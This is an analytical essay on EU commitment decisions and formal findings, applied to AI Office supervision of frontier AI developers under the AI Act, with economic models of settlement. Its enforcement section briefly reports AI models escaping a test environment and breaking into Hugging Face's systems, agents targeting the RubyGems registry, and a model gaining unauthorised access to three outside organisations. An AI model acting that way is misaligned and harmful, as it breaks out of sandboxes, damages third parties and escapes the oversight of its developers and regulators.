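# Negotiated commitments and formal findings in the supervision of frontier AI developers

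## Two ways to close a case against a company

A commitment decision makes the promises a company has offered legally binding and closes the case without ruling on whether the company broke the law. A formal finding establishes that the company broke the law, usually with an order to stop and often with a fine. EU competition law has offered both since May 2004. They are known by their article numbers in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), Article 9 for commitment decisions and Article 7 for formal findings. Competition lawyers also call formal findings infringement or prohibition decisions.

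The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this law and used both tools in 2025. It fined Google €2.95 billion for abusive practices in online advertising technology. It also accepted Microsoft's commitments to separate Teams from Office 365 and Microsoft 365 and to make its products work better with those of rivals. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb covers both cases in its review of the year, *EU Competition Enforcement in 2025*.

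Later EU laws adopted the idea of commitments. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, includes a version of them, and the Commission accepted commitments from Meta under it at the end of November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Article 93 of the AI Act contains another version for the developers of the most capable AI models. Nobody yet knows whether such settlements suit a technology that changes within weeks. Most of the available evidence comes from competition law, which has used both commitments and formal findings for more than two decades.

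### How a competition case begins

The EU treaties ban agreements that restrict competition (Article 101) and the abuse of a dominant market position (Article 102). A case can start with a complaint, a whistleblower's report, a wider inquiry into a sector or the European Commission's own suspicion. Cartel members can also confess in the hope of lenient treatment, according to the Commission's *Procedures in Article 101 Investigations*.

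Officials then gather evidence by sending the company requests for information, generally giving it at least two weeks to answer, or by inspecting its premises, where they can copy records, seal rooms and question staff. If the case seems to merit priority, the Commission opens formal proceedings with a decision that names the companies and briefly describes the suspected conduct.

Antitrust cases have no specific time limits, according to the European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), an account of its procedures written for an international network of competition authorities. In merger reviews, by contrast, the law gives the Commission 25 working days for a first look and 90 for an in-depth investigation, with some extensions. Some antitrust cases also end with neither kind of decision. Heim (2021), in *The Curious Case of the European Commission's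 Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*, found that the Commission had closed a fifth of its abuse investigations over about 20 years without any finding, although it had formally made them a priority.

### The commitment route

A company under investigation can propose commitments at any time, and the Commission encourages it to do so early. The European Union's *Commitment Decisions in Antitrust Cases* (2016), submitted to the OECD, describes the next steps. Officials first meet the company, explain their concerns and set a timetable. Once they believe the company is serious, the Commission issues a preliminary assessment, which summarises the main facts and identifies the competition problems without reaching a verdict. The company then normally has one month to submit its offer.

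The company enters these talks under the threat of a formal finding. Article 9 applies only where the Commission intends to order an end to an infringement, and the Commission can reject any offer. The company can also end the talks at any time, in which case the Commission can normally return to the Article 7 procedure.

An offer can be structural, such as selling a power plant or a gas network, or behavioural, meaning a promise to act in a certain way. IBM's offer was behavioural. The Commission was worried about how IBM treated independent firms that maintained its mainframe computers, and IBM committed to supply those firms with spare parts and technical information on fair terms. Both types of commitment must meet the Commission's concerns and be worded unambiguously. They must also be "self-executing", meaning that carrying them out does not depend on a third party that has made no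 commitment.

The Commission next runs a market test. It publishes a summary of the case and the main content of the commitments, and gives rivals, customers and other interested parties at least one month to comment. Officials tell the company the substance of the replies, and the company may improve its offer. After consulting an advisory committee of national competition authorities, the Commission makes the commitments binding by decision, often for a fixed number of years, and declares that there are no longer grounds for action. Interested third parties then have two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

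The company usually reports to the Commission at intervals on whether it is keeping its commitments, and its competitors have good reason to complain if they see a breach. In many cases, an independent monitoring trustee also checks compliance and reports to the Commission. The company proposes and pays the trustee, which can be a person or a firm. The European Union's *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), a later paper for the OECD, describes trustees as fairly standard and especially useful where a remedy involves technical matters that the Commission is not well equipped to handle.

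The Commission can fine a company that breaks a binding commitment up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding year. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. In either case it has to prove only that the company broke the commitment, not that the original conduct was illegal. By late 2022 it had imposed such a fine once, on Microsoft in 2013.

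The Commission may also reopen the case if the facts behind the decision have materially changed, or if the parties breach their commitments or gave incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. It does not have to reopen the case, and if it does and wants a formal finding, it must still do the work that the settlement avoided and prove an infringement.

Parts of this procedure may change. ICLE, a law and economics research group, noted in its comments on a Commission consultation that the Commission wanted to make commitment procedures faster and easier. *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (MLex, 2025) gave a timetable with agreement among the member states due no earlier than 2027, so the 2003 rules still apply.

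### The formal finding

Under Article 7, the Commission has to prove its case. It sends the company a statement of objections, which sets out the alleged infringement and the evidence for it. The company can then inspect the Commission's file, apart from confidential material, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing before an independent Hearing Officer. Exercising these rights takes time, and access to the file alone often involves long negotiations over whose business secrets are in it.

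The Commission sometimes drops some or all of its objections at this stage. If it does not, it drafts a decision and consults the same advisory committee, which meets a second time if the draft includes a fine. The full college of Commissioners then adopts the decision. The decision can cover conduct that has already stopped if the Commission has a legitimate interest in making the finding. That could matter for a product its maker has since withdrawn.

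The Commission usually issues a short order requiring the company to end the infringement and refrain from any conduct with the same or an equivalent object or effect. The company decides how to comply. In the 2018 Google Android decision, for example, the Commission set a deadline and Google chose the measures, including a screen on which users pick their search provider. The Commission can impose more specific remedies but rarely does.

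To set a fine, the European Commission takes up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product concerned and multiplies that by the number of years the infringement lasted. Its *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) explains that it can then raise the amount, for a repeat offender for example, or lower it, for limited involvement. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the company's total annual turnover. At a rate of 15%, a company that sold €1 billion of the product each year for four years would be fined €600 million, but if its total annual turnover is €5 billion, the cap reduces the fine to €500 million.

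The company can appeal to the General Court, which may annul the decision and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is possible only on questions of law.

### What each side gains and gives up

A commitment decision spares the company a fine and a finding that it broke the law. The company also writes the first draft of its own obligations, and its legal costs and bad publicity end sooner. It is also safer from lawsuits, because a victim who sues has to prove the infringement, the amount of the damage and the link between them. After a formal finding, the victim has to prove only the damage and the link, because national courts may not contradict the finding.

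A company that offers commitments does give up the chance of being cleared by a fuller investigation. Commitments can also go further than anything the Commission could have imposed under Article 7, and the company is badly placed to challenge them in court because it offered them itself. Mariniello (2014), in *Commitments or Prohibition?*, a policy brief for the think tank Bruegel, notes a less respectable advantage of fighting on, which is that the company can keep any profits from the conduct for as long as the case lasts.

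By accepting commitments, the Commission saves effort, gets comments from the market on the remedy and can concentrate on future conduct. In its 2022 paper, it adds that commitments may work faster, which would matter most in digital markets, where a slow case can end after the competitors have gone. The Commission is describing its own tool, so the claim needs some care. In its 2016 paper, the EU concedes that a commitment case can take longer than a formal finding would have, if the company drags out the talks or the market test shows the offer is inadequate. Mariniello compared actual cases and concluded that nobody should take the speed advantage for granted.

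When the Commission accepts commitments instead of issuing a formal finding, it mainly loses deterrence and legal clarity. A formal finding punishes the company and counts against it if it reoffends. It also explains the law at length, and the courts often review it. Mariniello compares two decisions on technology companies. The one that accepted commitments from Rambus ran to 17 pages, four of them on the practices that had raised concerns. The one against Intel ran to 518 pages, with 225 on how the company had abused its dominance. Two decisions are a small sample, and the European Union replies that some commitment decisions have given companies useful guidance too. Still, a commitment decision will normally explain less of the law, because it only has to describe the Commission's concerns, while a formal finding has to survive an appeal.

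Mariniello also sees a perverse incentive. The newer the legal theory, the more likely a court is to reject it, and so the more tempted the Commission is to settle. But other companies most need a ruling when the theory is new. If he is right, the problem should be worse in a field where almost every case is new.

The Commission does not use Article 9 commitments for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, for two reasons. First, the regulation's preamble rules out commitments where the Commission intends to impose a fine, and the Commission regards fines as necessary to deter an offence this serious. Second, a cartel member has nothing useful to offer. The remedy for price-fixing is to stop fixing prices, which the law already requires, and the European Union says that the Commission should not accept a bare promise to obey the law. In the separate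 procedure that EU lawyers call a cartel "settlement", the companies admit their part and get 10% off the fine, and the case ends in a formal finding.

The same reasoning applies outside cartels. Commitments work best where the problem is recent, the fix is clear and future conduct matters more than punishment. The 2016 paper suggests that a simple order to stop may be more efficient where a remedy would need too much detail, since the Commission should not become a day-to-day regulator of the market.

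### Frontier AI and the five questions

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The AI Act calls these models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that the harm they cause could spread widely across the EU. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the companies that provide them, so it would negotiate commitments with a frontier developer.

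Frontier AI developers already make many promises about safety. Most are pledges, which are public promises that no authority has made binding. A company might announce that it will test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. If it later stops testing, it may face criticism, and perhaps a claim under some other law, but no regulator can fine it simply for breaking the pledge. If the Commission had accepted the same promise in a commitment decision, breaking it would be an offence in itself.

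A binding commitment can still suffer from commitment drift, meaning that it loses its effect because the product, the market or the company's practice has moved away from what the text assumed. Suppose the developer's binding promise covers "every new model", and the company then stops releasing new models and instead updates an existing one every week. It may be keeping to the letter of its commitment even though the tests no longer happen, which would leave the Commission with no breach to fine. The Commission could argue that the facts have materially changed and reopen the case, but it would first have to notice the change. An order under Article 7 may hold up better because it also covers conduct with an equivalent effect, though disputes over what counts as equivalent could take a long time too.

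Whether commitments suit frontier AI comes down to five questions.

- Speed: does a commitment decision change a company's conduct sooner than a formal finding would? The month for an offer and the month or more for a market test can by themselves outlast the version of a model that prompted the case.
- Monitoring: can the regulator, or a trustee, tell whether the company is keeping its promise? Each update can alter how a model behaves, so a check on one version may say little about the next.
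- Precedent: does the outcome tell other companies what the law requires? New techniques keep raising legal questions that no court has answered, and a case that ends without a ruling leaves them open.
- Drift: does the commitment still do its job a year or two later? The faster the models change, the sooner a text written around today's products stops fitting them.
- Changed behaviour: do companies act differently afterwards, including those that were not part of the case? A developer is usually at work on its next model before a case about the last one ends, so a remedy that fixes only the old model achieves little.

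## What the AI Act allows the Commission to settle

The AI Act lets the European Commission make a developer's commitments binding only in fairly narrow cases. The developer must provide a model with systemic risk and offer the commitments during formal talks with the AI Office, and the commitments must reduce that risk. The Commission cannot settle disputes about copyright or missing paperwork this way. The Act also covers commitments in far less detail than competition law does, and it is unclear whether the Commission can fine a provider for breaking one.

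The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Because there is so little enforcement practice to consult, their exact wording matters more than usual.

### From questions to measures

The Act gives the Commission three powers over model providers that are meant to escalate, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). Under Article 91, it can require documents and information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, warns of a systemic risk. For this evaluation, it can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

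Under Article 93 the Commission can request measures. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright policy and the appointment of a representative in the EU
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

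"Request" is a mild word for this, since the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The list in Article 93 mentions only Articles 53 and 54. It omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk: to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. To request better safety work, the Commission apparently has to treat it as risk mitigation and evaluate the model first. Oddly, the Act sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", like any other measure.

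Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU product law gives other companies. The Commission must state its grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it imposes a measure.

### Fines and formal findings

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for these failures as for the others.

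A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The maximum would be €1.2 billion under the DSA, where the ceiling is 6%, and €2 billion under competition law. For a provider with a turnover of €400 million, 3% would be only €12 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

A fining decision under Article 101 of the AI Act is also the closest the Act comes to a formal finding against a model provider. In competition law, the Commission can find an infringement and order the company to stop without fining it. The AI Act has no such separate decision for models. If a provider broke the rules without intent or negligence, the Commission could request measures but apparently could not make a finding under Article 101. A case is therefore less likely to end in a ruling that other companies can learn from, even if the provider offers no commitments.

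Article 101 also refers to "periodic penalty payments", like the daily penalties in competition law, but does not specify their rate or when the Commission may impose them. Such penalties are useful against a company that would rather pay a single fine and continue the infringement.

### The procedural rules of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and for the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

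When the Commission seeks access to a model, it can ask for anything the provider's own employees can use, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot see which tests officials are running. This should help with monitoring, because a company that knows the test can prepare its model for it, and a promised safeguard might then work only in the test.

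Article 5(3) of the regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 gives it a similar power in competition law, but only if the threatened damage is irreparable as well as serious.

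Interim measures are, in theory, the Commission's fastest tool, but a provider could challenge them because the AI Act does not mention interim measures for models. Article 101 only requires the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings, and a new power to block a product arguably goes beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request a restriction or recall. Article 101 also does not list breach of an interim measure as a ground for a fine.

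The ordinary procedure for imposing a fine is lighter than in competition law. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file, which may prevent some of the long negotiations over business secrets that slow competition cases.

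Commitments are attractive mainly because they are faster than formal findings, so the case for them would be weaker if the AI Act made formal findings much quicker. It may not, because the technical evidence, rather than the procedure, could take the most time.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, and the overall limit is normally ten years. A provider therefore gains little by dragging out the talks until the time limit expires, but it could still drag them out until it has replaced the model.

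### What a provider can offer

The Commission's power to accept commitments comes from a single sentence in the AI Act, Article 93(3). If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during the structured dialogue, to implement measures that mitigate a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

A provider might promise to run its most dangerous tests only on computers with no internet access, or to let outside experts examine each new model before release. It could not settle a complaint about a poor summary of its training data with such a promise, and the provider of a less capable model could not use the procedure at all.

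Article 93(3) also covers only commitments offered during the structured dialogue that comes before a request for measures. The AI Office can hold structured dialogues before it requests information or access to a model too, but the paragraph doesn't refer to those. If a provider made an offer in one of them, the AI Office could presumably invite it to a second dialogue and have it repeat the offer there.

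It is less clear whether the Commission has to evaluate the model before it can accept an offer. The better reading seems to be that it does not. Article 93(3) mentions only "a systemic risk", not one that an evaluation has confirmed, and nothing in Article 93(2) requires an evaluation before the dialogue. The argument for the other reading is that the dialogue takes place before a measure is requested, and the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so an offer made before any evaluation is premature. Allowing earlier offers would make commitments much faster, since the parties could agree on a fix before the Commission had finished studying the problem, but the Commission would know less about the model when judging whether the fix was good enough.

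### How the three laws compare

Christoph writes that Article 93(3) closely resembles the commitment procedure in competition law. The basic bargain is the same, but Article 93(3) leaves out many of the procedure's details.

| | AI Act, Article 93(3) | Regulation 1/2003, Article 9 | DSA, Article 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may offer | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Any company under investigation | Providers of very large online platforms and search engines |
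| Trigger | A structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure | A preliminary assessment, where the Commission intends to order an end to an infringement | Formal proceedings |
| What the offer must do | Mitigate a systemic risk at EU level | Meet the Commission's competition concerns | Ensure compliance with the DSA |
| Market test | None prescribed | Required by Article 27(4), at least one month | None prescribed |
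| Duration | Not specified | The decision may be for a fixed period | Not specified |
| Monitoring trustee | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in Article 9, but common in practice | Not mentioned, though Article 72 allows outside experts and auditors |
| Reopening | Not in the Act. The 2026 implementing regulation allows it for breach, ineffective measures, bad information or a significant change in systemic risk | Material change in the facts, breach, or bad information | Material change in the facts, breach, or bad information |
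| Penalty for breach | Not named. If Article 101 applies, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 10% of total turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover or income |

Some of these omissions matter little, because a provider can offer an end date or a trustee as part of its commitments, and the Commission can refuse an offer that lacks them. Trustees in competition cases already work this way. The lack of a market test or a penalty is harder to remedy, because an agreement between the Commission and one provider cannot create a right for other companies to comment or a power to punish.

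Article 93 does not require the Commission to publish a commitment decision, whereas the DSA does. If a decision is unpublished, other developers cannot learn from the settlement, and outsiders cannot report a breach because they do not know what the developer promised.

### Reopening a settled case

Article 6(2) of the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings if a measure turns out to be ineffective, even if the provider has done everything it promised. In this respect it goes further than competition law. The Commission can also reopen proceedings if the systemic risk the model poses changes significantly. Both grounds could help with commitment drift. For example, if a provider promises a filter that blocks questions about making weapons, users may have learned to get past it six months later. The Commission could then reopen proceedings under Article 6(2) because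 the filter no longer works, whereas in competition law it would have to argue that the facts had materially changed.

Article 6(2) is less helpful if the provider moves on to another model, because it concerns a change in the risks of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". If the provider withdraws that model and releases a more capable one, the old model's risks have not increased. The list of grounds is not exhaustive, so the Commission might still reopen the case, and it could always start a new one. A provider and the Commission could avoid this dispute by writing commitments that cover successor models.

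Another problem is that Article 6(2) is about reopening fining proceedings that the Commission has closed, while the structured dialogue can happen before any such proceedings begin. In that case the Commission would have to open proceedings for the first time, after declaring that it had no further grounds for action. It would presumably argue that the declaration held only as long as the commitments did.

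### Commitments without a market test

The AI Act does not mention a market test, possibly because the legislators thought one unnecessary. The DSA does not require one either. Competition commitments usually have to work for particular rivals, such as firms that need spare parts, whereas safety commitments protect the public. Publishing a safety commitment for consultation could also be risky if it describes how a company guards its model weights or which attacks its safeguards fail to stop. A month of consultation is also a long time if a dangerous model is already in use.

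However, outsiders may know more about AI safety than they do about most competition remedies. Independent researchers often find the weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and companies that build products on the model know how it behaves in use. The Commission can choose whether to hear them, with one exception. Under Article 6(1) of the implementing regulation, if a complaint from a downstream provider (a company that builds on someone else's model) led to fining proceedings, the Commission must hear that provider before closing them. This right does not apply if the case ends in commitments before proceedings open, and it does not extend to researchers or the public.

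Article 93 does not require a market test of proposed commitments, but the Commission could run one voluntarily. It could publish a summary without the sensitive details and allow two weeks for replies, or consult the scientific panel in confidence where even a summary would reveal too much. Skipping the test saves time in urgent cases, but it makes the quality of the remedy depend heavily on the AI Office's own expertise.

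### Can the Commission fine a broken commitment?

In competition law, breaking a binding commitment is an offence in itself. This is less certain under the AI Act, because Article 101(1) allows a fine for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93" but does not mention commitments.

The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is a measure requested under Article 93. The article is headed "Power to request measures", and providers commit under it to implement mitigation measures. The implementing regulation also refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments, which suggests that the Commission already sees them this way. The Commission could also rely on the broader ground for fines in Article 101(1)(a), infringement of the relevant provisions of the Act. A court might hesitate to conclude that the legislators had created a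 binding decision that a company could ignore without being fined.

A provider would reply that a commitment is not a measure requested by the Commission, because the company offers it in a dialogue that takes place before any request. If the dialogue succeeds, the Commission never requests anything. The implementing regulation also lists breached commitments separately from ineffective measures, and in any case the Commission cannot use its own procedural rules to add an offence to the Act. The legislators had commitments in mind when they wrote Article 101, which requires the Commission to take them into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Yet they left breach of a commitment out of the list of offences, whereas Regulation 1/2003 and the DSA both include it expressly.

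The provider's argument fits the wording better. EU law also requires penalties to have a clear legal basis, which makes a broad reading of Article 101 harder to defend. A court could still prefer the Commission's reading because it makes the system work.

Even if the provider is right, the Commission could respond to a broken commitment by reopening the case, requesting the same measures under Article 93(1) and fining the provider if it refused. It could also try to prove the original infringement. Either course would require much of the work that the settlement was supposed to avoid, possibly after the company has replaced the model. The Commission could reduce this risk by formally requesting the promised measures alongside the commitment decision, though for mitigation measures it would first need an evaluation. A short amendment to Article 101 would be simpler.

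### Commitments for AI systems

The legislators could have added those words in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. The regulation left Articles 93 and 101 unchanged but created a second commitment power that is much closer to the DSA's.

The new power concerns AI systems rather than models. A model is the underlying technology, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot. With some exceptions, the amended Article 75(1) puts the AI Office in charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the model. It does the same for systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over these systems, the penalties, and the safeguards for companies.

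Article 75b lets the operator of such a system offer commitments to comply with any relevant provision of the Act, not just to reduce a systemic risk. The AI Office can reopen the case on the same three grounds as in competition law. If it considers the offer inadequate, it must reject it in a reasoned decision. Article 75c expressly makes breach of a commitment punishable by fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and by periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Article 75d requires the AI Office to publish its commitment decisions, but there is still no market test.

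The European Parliament and Council made breach of a commitment an offence for systems but not for models in the same year and the same Act, which strengthens the provider's argument about Article 101. Leaving out models could also have been an oversight, since the Omnibus was mainly meant to simplify other parts of the Act.

A company like OpenAI could face both procedures for what users see as one product. If its chatbot failed to tell people that they were talking to a machine, the system rules would apply, and the company could clearly be punished for breaking a commitment. If the underlying model posed a systemic risk, which is a more serious problem, the model rules would apply, and it is less certain that a broken commitment could be punished.

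The procedure for systems is not yet complete, as the Commission's detailed rules were still a draft in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, broadly supported the draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* but asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

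### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

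Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It did not send these safety questions to every frontier developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Of the two sets of inquiries, only the safety ones could end in commitments under Article 93.

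In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. However, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Both accounts could be true, for example if the disclosure came after the blog post.

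In September, independent security researchers revealed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the AI Office knew about the incident but had received no official report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" but is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A commitment could settle that question for OpenAI by listing the kinds of incident it must report, while a formal finding could settle it for every company.

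*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office had turned to individual companies by October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Anthropic case concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

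Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. That could make a settlement attractive to both the Commission and the companies, since each would avoid the risk of an unfavorable court ruling on the exemption. Other developers would still not know whether the Act applies to their tests. Mariniello warned about the same incentive to settle in competition law.

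The AI Office also has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A small team has good reason to prefer settlements to long cases, but it would have to monitor every commitment it accepted, and models change often.

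None of these accounts mentions a structured dialogue under Article 93 or a commitment decision. Virkkunen's "close dialogue" with some providers may have been informal, and so may the Commission's later contacts with OpenAI and others about planned changes to their safety techniques. Article 93 does not require publication, so a structured dialogue could also be under way without the public knowing.

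### Christoph's case for early commitments

Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in May 2026 that the AI Office should use structured dialogues to address concerns before they reach the fining stage. In Christoph's view, commitments could become a powerful tool if the Commission uses them early and transparently. Good commitments would show that the Act can change companies' behavior without years of litigation, but providers would conclude from vague, non-binding assurances that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

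The argument rests partly on the DSA. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its enforcement powers under that law, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It imposed no fines in the first year, but Christoph believes that companies took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. The AI Office's first year of enforcement could have a similar effect, so Christoph also suggested sending early information requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that had not signed, such as Meta, would face closer scrutiny.

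The Commission has good practical reasons to seek commitments early. Unlike a fine two years later, a promise made while a company is still designing its next model can affect that model. Early commitments would also help the AI Office learn, while it still has few cases, what it can check.

But the Act supports this plan less well than Christoph suggests. Commitments under Article 93(3) can address systemic risks, not compliance concerns in general. Transparency would depend on the Commission's goodwill. The commitments' binding force, which distinguishes them from vague assurances, is in doubt as long as Article 101 names no penalty for breaching them. The Commission could make up for much of this in its first decision by publishing the commitments, covering successor models and formally requesting the same measures. If it omits these steps, later providers will probably ask for the same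 terms.

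## What economic models say about settling or proving a breach

Commitments can end harm sooner than a formal finding, but a company that expects to escape a fine has less reason to obey the law. Economists call this a loss of deterrence. Whether settling is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves and how many companies the threat of a fine would have stopped from breaking the law.

A small change in the number of companies that break the law can reverse which approach does less harm, as an example with illustrative figures shows. In the example, ten companies could all profit from the same illegal practice. If settlement is always on offer, six of them break the law, and each does 20 units of harm before its commitments take effect, for a total of 120. If the regulator normally insists on a formal finding, only two break the law, but each does 50 units of harm because the case takes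 longer. The total is 100, so formal findings are better. If three companies broke the law under that policy, the total would be 150, and settlement would be better.

A regulator knows roughly how long its cases take, but it cannot count the companies that considered breaking the law and decided not to. In this example, one more or one fewer such company reverses the answer. Evidence that settlements are fast is therefore not enough to show that they reduce harm overall.

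### Three models of the same choice

Economists have studied the choice between settling and proving a breach as a game between one regulator and one company. They specify what each side wants and knows, then work out its best moves. Choné, Souam and Vialfont (2012), in *Commitments in Antitrust*, focus on how the prospect of settling affects whether a company breaks the law (a later version appeared in 2014 as *On the optimal use of commitment decisions under European competition law*). Gautier and Petit (2018), in *Optimal enforcement of competition policy*, ask how strong a remedy the regulator can obtain. Polo and Rey (2022), in *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments*, let the company design the settlement offer.

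| | Choné and colleagues | Gautier and Petit | Polo and Rey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What only the company knows | Its profit from the practice | Whether the harm is major or minor | Whether the practice is harmful or beneficial, and what it costs to adopt |
| Opening move | The regulator announces how often it will allow settlement | The company adopts the practice | The company decides whether to adopt the practice |
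| Who proposes the remedy | The company, if the regulator invites an offer | The regulator, on a take-it-or-leave-it basis | The company |
| What a commitment does | Ends the practice completely and at once | Removes some amount of harm, possibly too little or too much | Cuts harm and profit by the same proportion |
| If there is no settlement | The regulator continues the case and may lose it | The regulator pays for a formal case or gives up | The regulator pays for an investigation or gives up |

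### Why more companies break the law when they can settle

In the model by Choné and colleagues, the company decides whether to break the law after learning how often the regulator will settle. The regulator then detects the practice with some probability. If the regulator invites commitments, the company can either stop immediately and pay nothing or contest the case. If it contests the case and loses, it pays a fine and has to stop.

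The model has three periods: before detection, during the investigation and after the decision. If the periods count equally, a company that faces only formal findings obeys the law when its profit per period is no more than

abF / (3 − ab),

where *a* is the chance of detection, *b* the chance that the regulator proves its case and *F* the fine. With a 50% chance of each and a fine of €11 million, the threshold is €1 million. A company that would make less than that from the practice stays honest, and one that would make more breaks the law.

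Once the regulator has caught a company, the first period's profit is safe and the fine is closer. The company now prefers to settle if its profit per period is below bF / (2 − b), or about €3.7 million. Companies with profits per period between €1 million and €3.7 million break the law, then offer commitments when they are caught. Those with higher profits contest the case, because the practice is worth the risk of a fine.

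If the regulator allows settlement in half its cases, the threshold below which companies stay honest falls from €1 million to about €0.6 million. If it always allows settlement, the threshold falls to zero, so every company tries the practice and stops only if the regulator catches it. Choné and colleagues call this a "wait-and-see strategy".

Settling can still be the better policy. It ends the practice during the investigation instead of after it, and it protects consumers against the risk that the regulator loses a good case. Whether to settle depends on which companies do the most harm. The companies that break the law only because they expect to settle are those with little to gain from breaking it. If they also do little harm, the regulator should always offer settlement, because it weakens deterrence only in minor cases and stops the serious ones sooner. If they do the most harm,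 the regulator should never settle. If harm is greatest among companies with either very small or very large gains, the best policy can be to settle some of the time.

These results depend on a commitment ending the practice completely and at once. If it only reduces the harm, or takes a year to have any effect, settlement loses much of its advantage but still weakens deterrence.

The regulator in the model also has a credibility problem. Before anyone breaks the law, it may want to announce that it will rarely settle. By the time the regulator has a case, the company has already made its decision, and settling looks better. Companies can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. In the 2014 version, the best policy is generally unenforceable unless the regulator can credibly announce it in advance. Choné and colleagues suggest public guidelines, but these help only if the regulator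 sticks to them when an attractive offer arrives.

### How strong a remedy the regulator can get

Gautier and Petit drop the assumption that a commitment solves the whole problem. In their model, the company knows how much harm it does, but both sides know only the odds that the regulator could prove the practice illegal.

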